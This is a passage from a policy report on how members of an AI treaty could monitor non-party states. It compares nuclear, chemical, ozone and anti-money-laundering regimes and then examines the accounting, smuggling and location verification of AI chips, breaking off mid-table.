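Seismic waves also cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough conventional explosion produces similar waves. To tell the difference, the monitoring network relies mainly on xenon. A nuclear explosion creates several radioactive forms of this gas, which reacts with almost nothing and can seep up through rock from an underground test. After North Korea's 2013 test, the network found nothing for almost two months. Then stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia collected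 five samples with an unusual ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m. By then, more than 99.9% of the xenon-133 from the explosion had decayed, because its half-life is only 5.25 days.

De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018), in *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, ran weather models backwards from those samples to find where the xenon could have come from. The North Korean test site was a likely source, but so was an area near the border between China and Mongolia. Nuclear power stations and medical isotope factories also release xenon, which partly explains the second area.

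The January 2016 evidence was weaker because the stations detected only xenon-133, so there was no isotope ratio to compare. In *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2017), the same team found that the gas was consistent with a delayed release from the test site, but could not rule out a civilian source near the Japanese station. That station had recorded six high readings in 2015 that nobody could link to North Korea.

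North Korea can also limit the gas that escapes. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea contained more than 99.9% of the radioactive material in 2009. The report allows that the event might have been a conventional explosion made to look nuclear. In practice, North Korea's announcements settled whether its tests were nuclear when xenon measurements could not. If a state had kept quiet, members' evidence of a nuclear test would have been stronger in some years than in others.

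The network can detect a nuclear test by a state that never signed because an explosion sends signals across borders whether or not the tester cooperates. Members only need to put sensors on their own territory and share the data. Because many governments own the network jointly, its findings are also harder to dismiss than one country's intelligence.

Physics also limits the network, which can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The CTBTO (2026) puts this at roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The network had recorded two seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but both were far too small for it to identify their cause. China denied testing. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) explains that the CTBTO cannot take the matter further because it cannot yet use on-site inspections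 or formal consultations. These become available only when the treaty enters into force, and even then they would cover only its parties.

Some arms controllers see the network as a model for AI. Researchers at an arms control workshop run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Their paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), proposes a Global AI Monitoring Network that would draw on power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that data centres submit voluntarily.

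This design is sensible for states inside a treaty, but the comparison mostly fails for non-parties. A grid operator or cloud company has to hand over that information, whereas seismic waves can be recorded without anyone's cooperation. Export records are the exception, since members hold their own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that every clause in their data that bans interference with national technical means, or concealment from them, comes from a bilateral treaty. A non-party would have made no such promise and could legally hide its data centres from satellites.

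### Orders from the Security Council

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After the IAEA asked to visit two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before the required three-month notice period ended. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, after a deal with the United States collapsed. In January 2003, it declared that it would be out of the treaty the next day, because it counted the notice it had already served in 1993. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

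North Korea was a party to the treaty before it withdrew, so members already had its declaration, measurements of its plutonium and plans of its main nuclear site at Yongbyon. Inspectors also returned to Yongbyon between 2007 and 2009. Members started with much better information than they ever had on Israel, but that information became less useful as North Korea built plants that no inspector had seen.

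The UN Security Council responded to North Korea's first nuclear test within five days. In Resolution 1718, of October 2006, it ordered the country to conduct no more tests, give up its nuclear weapons and comply with the rules that bind members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also banned trade in nuclear items and major weapons, and set up a committee to oversee the sanctions. North Korea has ignored these orders and tested five more times. In September 2026, it rejected another call to stop as a "grave political provocation", according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026).

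The sanctions on North Korea also produced information. In 2009, the UN Security Council created a panel of experts to investigate violations, which published regular reports for 15 years based on shipping records, satellite images, interviews and material from governments. The experts could not enter North Korea, but they could investigate the ships, banks and front companies it used in other countries, which the Council had asked to cooperate.

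In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while China abstained and the other 13 Council members voted in favour. Russia was by then buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and the panel had begun to report on the trade. The panel's work ended on 30 April. The sanctions remain in force, because lifting them would take a new resolution that other permanent members could veto.

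Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement for the panel in October 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team can collect much the same evidence as the panel did, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China takes part. Both can dismiss its findings as the work of one political camp. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note a related pattern in inspection treaties, where states tend not to demand a challenge inspection of a suspect whose patron is a great power. An AI treaty that relied on the Council to monitor a non-party could lose its monitors in the same way, even years after the Council first agreed to send them.

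The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The resolution requires all states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state groups, to secure sensitive materials and to control exports. It binds every UN member, including India, Israel and Pakistan. Pakistan, which then had a seat on the Council, voted for it.

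A committee reviews the reports that governments submit and helps them draft laws, but it does not carry out inspections. The resolution also does not restrict states' own weapons programmes, which is probably why it passed unanimously. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to register large computing clusters and police the companies that use them. This would help most with small states that host foreign firms, but it would do little about a government running its own programme.

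### What the members got for their efforts

At the start of 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had about 180 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50, and that North Korea had enough material for up to 40 more. Analysts base such figures on estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state could have made, and no inspector has checked the figures. They could be wrong by dozens of warheads, but nobody seriously doubts which states have an arsenal or roughly how large it is.

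Trade restrictions delayed weapons programs, though it is hard to say by how much. India did not test again until 1998, 24 years after its first test, but its own political choices explain part of that gap. None of the instruments gave members a right to enter a military site without the state's consent, and none stopped a government determined to have the bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived some states building nuclear weapons outside it because it could tolerate a few failures. Most of its members still benefit from it if Pakistan has 170 warheads, and they can accept not knowing whether the true number is 150 or 190. A treaty to halt frontier AI could tolerate neither such failures nor such uncertainty, if Scher and colleagues are right that it has to cover every country.

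## How the chemical weapons, ozone and money-laundering regimes deal with outsiders

Nuclear suppliers withhold goods from non-parties, and the test-ban network detects non-parties' explosions. The chemical weapons and ozone regimes have applied similar methods to ordinary industrial goods, which resemble AI chips more closely than reactors do. The money-laundering regime has no treaty and puts pressure on outsiders through their need for foreign banks.

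### Chemicals that members may not sell

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. By 2023, it had 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed it, and Israel had signed but not ratified.

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, each with its own rule on trade with non-parties. The rules are in an annex published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, only to other members. Schedule 2 covers ingredients with some civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and inks. Members could sell these to non-parties for the treaty's first three years, but such sales have been banned since April 2000. Schedule 3 covers chemicals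 that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Members may still sell these to a non-party if its government certifies the quantity, the purpose and the final user, and promises not to pass them on.

The prospect of a trade ban put pressure even on the United States. During the Senate's 1997 debate on ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out despite facing the same restrictions for more than a quarter of a century.

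Trade bans also depend on customs officers and national laws. The OPCW (2024) found that 32 of the 193 parties had passed none of the legislation it tracks, and that only 130 had laws fully covering the reporting of Schedule 2 transfers. The treaty's schedules omit isopropanol, a common solvent, and hydrogen fluoride, which can be used together to make sarin. In 2013, the German government acknowledged that it had approved the export to Syria of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, that have civilian uses but can also help to make sarin.

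Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. That makes AI chips most like Schedule 3 chemicals, which members can sell to outsiders in return for a certificate. The certificate is only a promise, and the seller's government has no right to inspect the chips once they arrive. Members that wanted more assurance would have to stop selling chips to outsiders, as they have with Schedule 2 chemicals.

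### The investigation in Syria

In early 2013, Syria had a large chemical arsenal and was not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so OPCW inspectors had no right to enter. The UN could still investigate, because in 1987 the General Assembly had authorised the Secretary-General to look into any member state's report that someone had used chemical or biological weapons. The Security Council endorsed this power in 1988, so Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon did not need a new Council resolution, which Russia could have vetoed. Syria had also joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, so the investigators were applying a rule it had accepted. But they could not enter the country without its consent.

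Syria itself requested the investigation. Its government said that rebels had fired a chemical rocket at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, on 19 March 2013, killing 25 people. It presumably expected a finding against its opponents. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a mission within two days, with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. France and Britain promptly reported other incidents, and the UN told Syria it had to consider every credible allegation. Talks over access lasted until mid-August.

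The team arrived in Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of the city. While Western governments were discussing air strikes, Syria agreed on 25 August to let the team visit Ghouta. The investigators worked there for four days during five-hour ceasefires.

The mission's final report, which the United Nations published as *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), lists 16 allegations. The mission had enough credible information to investigate seven, and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five, on a large scale in Ghouta and on a smaller scale in the other four. Its mandate did not include identifying who was responsible.

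The mission was strict about evidence. Russia gave it a report of sarin in samples from Khan al-Asal, and France did the same for the town of Saraqeb, but the mission relied on neither because it could not verify who had handled the samples. It never reached Saraqeb, but one victim was taken to Turkey and died on the way to hospital. Members of the mission watched the autopsy there, and her organs showed clear signs of sarin. The mission could not visit Khan al-Asal either, and the long wait for access had made any soil samples nearly worthless, so it relied on interviews and hospital records for that site.

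Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, two days before the UN released the mission's findings on Ghouta. The threat of American air strikes seems to have influenced that decision more than the investigation did. The United States and Russia had just agreed on a plan to remove the arsenal, and the Security Council made the plan binding later that month. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

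Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, and government forces used sarin again in 2017. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it suspected more than 100 remaining sites, far more than Syria had ever declared. Treaty members had not obtained a full account of the weapons program, even with inspectors in the country and a binding UN Security Council resolution.

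A similar mechanism for AI could be useful after a non-party's system had done harm abroad, because investigators could examine the damaged computers without entering that state. It would do little to help find a training run, which harms nobody while it is running.

### Making it costly to stay outside the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 aimed to phase them out, but its negotiators feared that production would move to countries that did not sign.

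Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, members stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from non-parties of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals, but decided this was not feasible.

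The article makes an exception that lets members trade with a non-party as though it had joined, if it submits the same data they do and they agree that it complies with the limits. An AI treaty could copy this by letting members sell chips to a non-party that opened all its computing to inspection. India's nuclear exemption was much looser, because India had to open only its civilian facilities.

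The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions changed the choice facing each government. In simplified form, a country stays out only if

cost of giving up CFCs > trade lost with members + help received for joining

Each country that joins the Montreal Protocol increases the trade that the remaining countries lose by staying out. Once enough large markets have joined, the others do better by joining too. By 2009, every UN member had ratified the protocol.

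Countries also had reasons to join the ozone treaty besides its trade restrictions. Chemical companies had developed substitutes for CFCs, so the cost of giving them up was falling. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply and, from the early 1990s, a fund to pay for the change. China and India held out until members promised the money, then joined in 1991 and 1992. Nobody can say how many countries would have joined because of the trade restrictions alone.

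For AI, the effect of a trade ban would depend on the kind of state outside the treaty. A small country with no frontier developers gives up little by joining, so losing access to chips and cloud services could easily persuade it to join. A government that expects frontier AI to bring it a decisive military or economic lead would be very reluctant to give it up, and a trade ban might not be enough to change its mind. If the United States stayed out, members that banned trade with it would cut themselves off from the largest supplier of AI chips and services.

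One proposal for AI goes further than the ozone treaty did. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions. States could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The import ban resembles the ozone treaty's ban on goods made with CFCs, which its members abandoned. Customs officers would probably find it even harder to tell whether a company had used a forbidden model to design a car or write its software.

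### How air samples exposed forbidden CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make foam, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen at a steadily increasing rate as old foam and refrigerators leaked what they still held.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the rise, so someone was probably making the gas again. Measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia as the source. That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported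 that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam.

A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, located much of the source in 2019. It used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 readings rise when the wind brings air from a polluted area. The researchers estimated how much gas each region was releasing by modelling the weather backward, the method also used for North Korea's xenon. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Most of the Chinese rise came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rest of the global increase was harder to trace because much of the world has no station close enough.

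China was a party to the protocol, but the scientists sampled air in South Korea and Japan, so they did not need China's consent and could have done the same if it had never joined. An outsider would be less likely to respond as China did. China had a commitment to uphold, and it inspected factories, prosecuted offenders and tightened its controls. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level.

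About six years passed between the rise in emissions and the study that located it. A non-party could complete three two-year training runs in that time. A network built to look for cheating would work faster than scientists who came across it by chance, but AI training releases no gas of its own. A data centre's heat and electricity use do not show what its chips are calculating. Other countries may notice a finished model if its owner releases it or uses it for cyberattacks, but by then it is too late to prevent the training.

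### Lists that banks enforce

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about 40 members. It is not based on a treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow them, mostly through nine regional bodies.

A team of experts from other countries reviews each jurisdiction's money-laundering laws, visits it and judges how well the laws work in practice. If the results are poor enough, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines the jurisdiction more closely and may put it on one of two public lists. Jurisdictions on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and the FATF asks all countries to take precautions or impose countermeasures against them. A jurisdiction cannot avoid this by refusing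 to take part, because refusal is a ground for closer examination.

Banks do most of the enforcing because the FATF cannot fine anyone. Member governments require them to check customers and transactions from high-risk countries more carefully. The EU also keeps its own list, and the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains that the Commission must identify outside countries with serious deficiencies. The checks are expensive and the penalties for missing something are large, so some banks stop dealing with a listed country altogether. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduces foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

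The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began its first listing campaign in 2000, aimed mainly at non-members. It examined 47 jurisdictions, listed 23 as uncooperative, and had removed all 23 by late 2006 after they changed their laws. Pakistan, which is not a member, was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 tasks to get off it. Pakistan has kept nuclear inspectors out of its weapons sites for half a century, but it let foreign assessors check its financial controls, probably because it had much less to lose by doing so.

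FATF pressure works poorly on states that have little left to lose or are too important to punish. North Korea has been on the black list since 2011 and still pays for weapons, partly with stolen cryptocurrency. Appel (2026) reports in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the FATF and two other international bodies have just concluded that the United States itself falls short. Banks can hardly cut off the United States, because it issues the dollar.

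It is also unclear how much crime the system prevents. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) puts the cost of compliance at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while authorities confiscate little and nobody measures the preventive effect.

### Whether the financial model would work for AI

Shlomit Wagman, who formerly chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants to use this model for AI. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, calls nuclear arms control "the wrong analogy" because private companies are developing AI on commercial infrastructure that already exists worldwide. Under her May 2026 proposal, governments would agree on broad norms, and independent panels would assess both states and companies. Those that met the criteria would gain market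 access, and the rest would face rising costs. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, and wants a wider group such as the G20 to reinforce it.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, September 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sudden rise in chip use or in the share of AI research that AI does itself, and slow down specified work when those signs appear. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Several of the warning signs would be visible mainly inside a company, so outsiders would still need some way to see them.

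Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommends the FATF model for the G7's AI process. The American think tank SCSP has similarly proposed peer review, with market consequences for members that break common rules.

The money-laundering model suits countries that host foreign AI companies or import their chips. These countries need cloud providers, investors and customers abroad, and members could tell those businesses to treat a country as high-risk until it passed a review. The review could start with public laws and company records, and members could count a refusal to cooperate against the country. Members could begin before a treaty was ratified.

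The money-laundering model is much weaker against a secret government programme. FATF assessors judge whether a country has sound laws and applies them, but they do not search for hidden sites. Banks also see the transactions they are asked to stop, while a state that already owns its chips can train a model without buying anything more from abroad. Being listed would not frighten the United States or China as it frightened Pakistan. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, money-laundering controls can tolerate failures that a halt on frontier AI might not.

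The table sets out what members of an AI treaty would need in order to use each method on a non-party.

| Method | What it depends on | What members would need for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical trade bans | a controllable input | control over the supply of AI chips | chips bought earlier or made at home |
| UN investigation in Syria | consent, or traces outside the country | a reported incident with evidence abroad | harm has already happened |
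| Ozone trade restrictions | a market that outsiders need | most major suppliers and buyers of AI inside the treaty | a state that values frontier AI more than the trade |
| CFC-11 measurements | a signal that crosses borders | a remote signal specific to AI training | nobody has found one |
| FATF lists | a market that outsiders need | cloud firms, investors and customers that act on a list | secret state programmes and great powers |

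## Counting the chips that reach non-parties

AI training needs chips that only a handful of companies can make. Members of a treaty could count those chips as they leave the factory and follow them to their buyers, mostly from their own territory. Training itself releases no gas that a neighbouring country could sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because distributed training would let many small sites do the work of a large one.

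### What members could count

An AI chip combines one or more processors, cut from a silicon wafer, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. Designers such as Nvidia and Google mostly pay other companies to make the parts. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto wafers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM.

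| Stage | Main companies | What members could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | orders and sales of each model | later resale |
| Lithography | ASML | machines sold, and where they stand | how many working chips each machine helps to make |
| Fabrication | TSMC | wafers processed and working processors | the real customer behind a front company |
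| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | stacks sold to each buyer | stacks that buyers have stockpiled |
| Packaging | TSMC | finished chips, one by one | chips packaged elsewhere |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell and others | chips in each server, and the buyer | servers diverted after delivery |

Counting at several stages would let members check one company's records against another's. Each chip from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, contains eight memory stacks. Suppose the memory makers delivered 8 million stacks for Blackwell chips and TSMC reported packaging 900,000 chips. Memory for another 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Some of it might be in a warehouse or have been damaged during packaging, but members would know which companies to ask.

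Epoch AI already publishes rough estimates of this kind. Its *AI chip components documentation* assigns parts to the quarter in which factories used them, because the finished chips are sold later and the two counts would otherwise not match.

Koopmanschap and Barten think members could track every new AI chip from fabrication to a monitored data centre, and could halt production at any factory they could not track. They consider only whether this is technically possible, not the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be considerable. Still, because so few companies are involved, tracking chips is the most workable part of any scheme for monitoring states outside the treaty.

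### The balance and its error

The basic sum resembles the one that nuclear inspectors do for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips scrapped − chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI's data, which run from 2022 to the end of 2025. They describe the total as 20.2 million chips, but the unit must be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's holdings as about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The figure of 1.12 million for China is in the same unit.

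| Entry | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 million |
| Scrapped | no estimate |
| Traced to an owner | 15.7 million |
| Not traced to a named owner | 4.5 million, of which Chinese companies hold 1.12 million |
| Traced to a particular facility | about 3 million |
| Not traced to a facility | about 17 million |

The balance requires knowing where the chips are, and about 17 million have not been located. Most of these are in the data centres of large cloud companies, but Epoch looked only for facilities big enough to confirm from public sources. Members could require companies under their jurisdiction to supply the addresses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could also trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced.

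These totals are already out of date. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all companies combined had produced by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts another 2 million from Google's chips in the third quarter. The world's stock will therefore more than double during the year.

An error of 1% in the 2025 total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for twenty facilities of 10,000 or five of 40,000. A facility of 40,000 could reach 10^27 FLOP in two years. For the 2026 stock, 1% is more than 400,000. To notice one missing 10,000-chip facility in the 2025 total, members would need the whole balance to be accurate to 0.05%.

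Public estimates are much less accurate than that. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure, because chip companies rarely publish exact sales. Members with access to the companies' own records could make much more accurate estimates. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so a factory can count its output exactly, and most errors would arise after the chips are made.

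Chips in transit are one source of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips run in a data centre. Nvidia ships almost 2 million H100-equivalents a month on average in 2026, so a one-month delay in reporting would leave far more chips unlocated than any secret programme would need.

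Scrap also complicates the count. Epoch deducts nothing for it, reasoning that most chips sold in recent years still work. That is sensible for a market estimate, but under a treaty, an owner could report working chips as broken and sell them to a non-party. Members would have to watch the chips being destroyed or collect the remains.

The oldest sales are the hardest to reconstruct because nobody was keeping records for a treaty at the time. But the stock of chips is growing so quickly that those sold in 2026 already make up more than half of it. Governments could require sellers to record serial numbers and destinations from now on, before agreeing on anything else. A treaty that started in a year or two would then begin with good records for most of the world's computing power.

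### Owners, locations and users

Epoch's data identify the owner of 78% of the world's AI computing power but the location of only 15%. Five American companies own more than 70% of the total, and they build data centres in many countries. Location matters more for a treaty. If an American company has a large data centre in a Gulf state that hasn't joined, members know who owns the chips and can give that company orders, but they can't stop the host government from seizing the building.

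Customs records give a rough indication of where chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In Epoch's ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. The two figures for China measure location and ownership respectively, over different periods, so they need not agree. But five percentage points of the 2025 total is about a million H100-equivalents, and a member government would want to know what explains the difference.

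A chip's user may be yet another party. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very few of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A non-party could rent computing power the same way without importing any chips. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home.

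Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but providers do not publish their rental figures. US export controls generally allowed such rentals until the Commerce Department tightened its limits in November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for rules requiring cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must.

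Chips that a non-party rents in a member state matter less, because monitoring there should catch a forbidden run. But if a non-party rents chips located in another non-party, inspectors would not see them, and a count of the renter's imports would not include them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its experience is the best available test of whether chip accounting would work against a determined buyer.

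Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and would fill sixteen facilities of 40,000 H100-equivalents each. The low end of the range would fill seven.

Epoch reached this range using two methods. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about 25% of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey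 market by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's method for the grey market builds on that work.

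To estimate China's total at the end of 2025, treaty members would add the smuggled chips to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies acquired openly. The central estimate is about 1.8 million, but the true figure could be between 1.4 million and 2.7 million. The gap between those bounds is more than thirty times the size of a 40,000-chip programme.

Trade records can show that chips have gone missing without showing who has them. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison works only if the buyer's customs service records the goods honestly, which a non-party hiding a programme would have good reason to prevent.

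An accounting system can also find gaps at individual companies by comparing the chips they import with the chips at their sites. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reporting that Epoch cites. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went.

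Inspectors must be sure that the chips they count are real. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes a December indictment alleging that smugglers set up replica servers to pass American inspections after shipping the real ones to China. The case has not yet gone to trial.

A treaty would probably do better than American export controls have done. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and US policy has shifted repeatedly. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months. That December, Washington announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). If all treaty members enforced one steady rule, smugglers would have fewer routes. But members would still have to explain why they expected to catch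 nearly everything when the best estimate is that existing controls catch a quarter.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip that could prove its own location would make the count much easier to keep up to date. In the usual design, the chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs the message with its key and replies, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so:

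distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away and can't be in China. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. A replica server would fail the test because it doesn't have the chip's key.

Scher and Thiergart say the key is the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could leave a small device in Singapore to respond in place of a chip that was elsewhere. They expect chips would need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on the method against a government. They also describe a version that adds a second processor beside an existing chip, which matters because tens of millions of H100-equivalents are already in use.

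The method can detect that chips are missing more readily than it can locate them, because a non-party would disconnect a secret cluster from the internet. Members would then know which chips had stopped responding and who had bought them, but they would still have to find out where the chips had gone.

The US Congress is considering a requirement of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman quotes the text that a House committee approved in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including signals from the chip and periodic inspections. Rehman objects that inspections at regular intervals would give a cheat time to prepare.

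The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that its text rules out any requirement for a "kill switch", so the bill would help find a diverted chip but not disable it.

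The bill's best chance is the annual defence act. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would probably include the bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for chip measures that committee members want in the act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill. Even if it does, the rule would cover only chips exported after the rule takes effect, and the Commerce Department could settle for inspections.

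### A non-party that makes its own chips

The discussion so far assumes that non-parties import their chips, but China is the main exception. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. China's total is higher because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also make their own chips and are expanding production.

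Huawei's output is small compared with the whole chip market, but large enough to matter to a treaty. One year's production would equip 22 facilities of 40,000 H100-equivalents each, so China could equip one by setting aside less than 5% of it. In practice it would probably need more chips than that, because Huawei's software uses the hardware less efficiently. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

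How much of this production members could count depends on where the parts come from. Epoch's estimate for 2026 divides up as follows:

| Huawei chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
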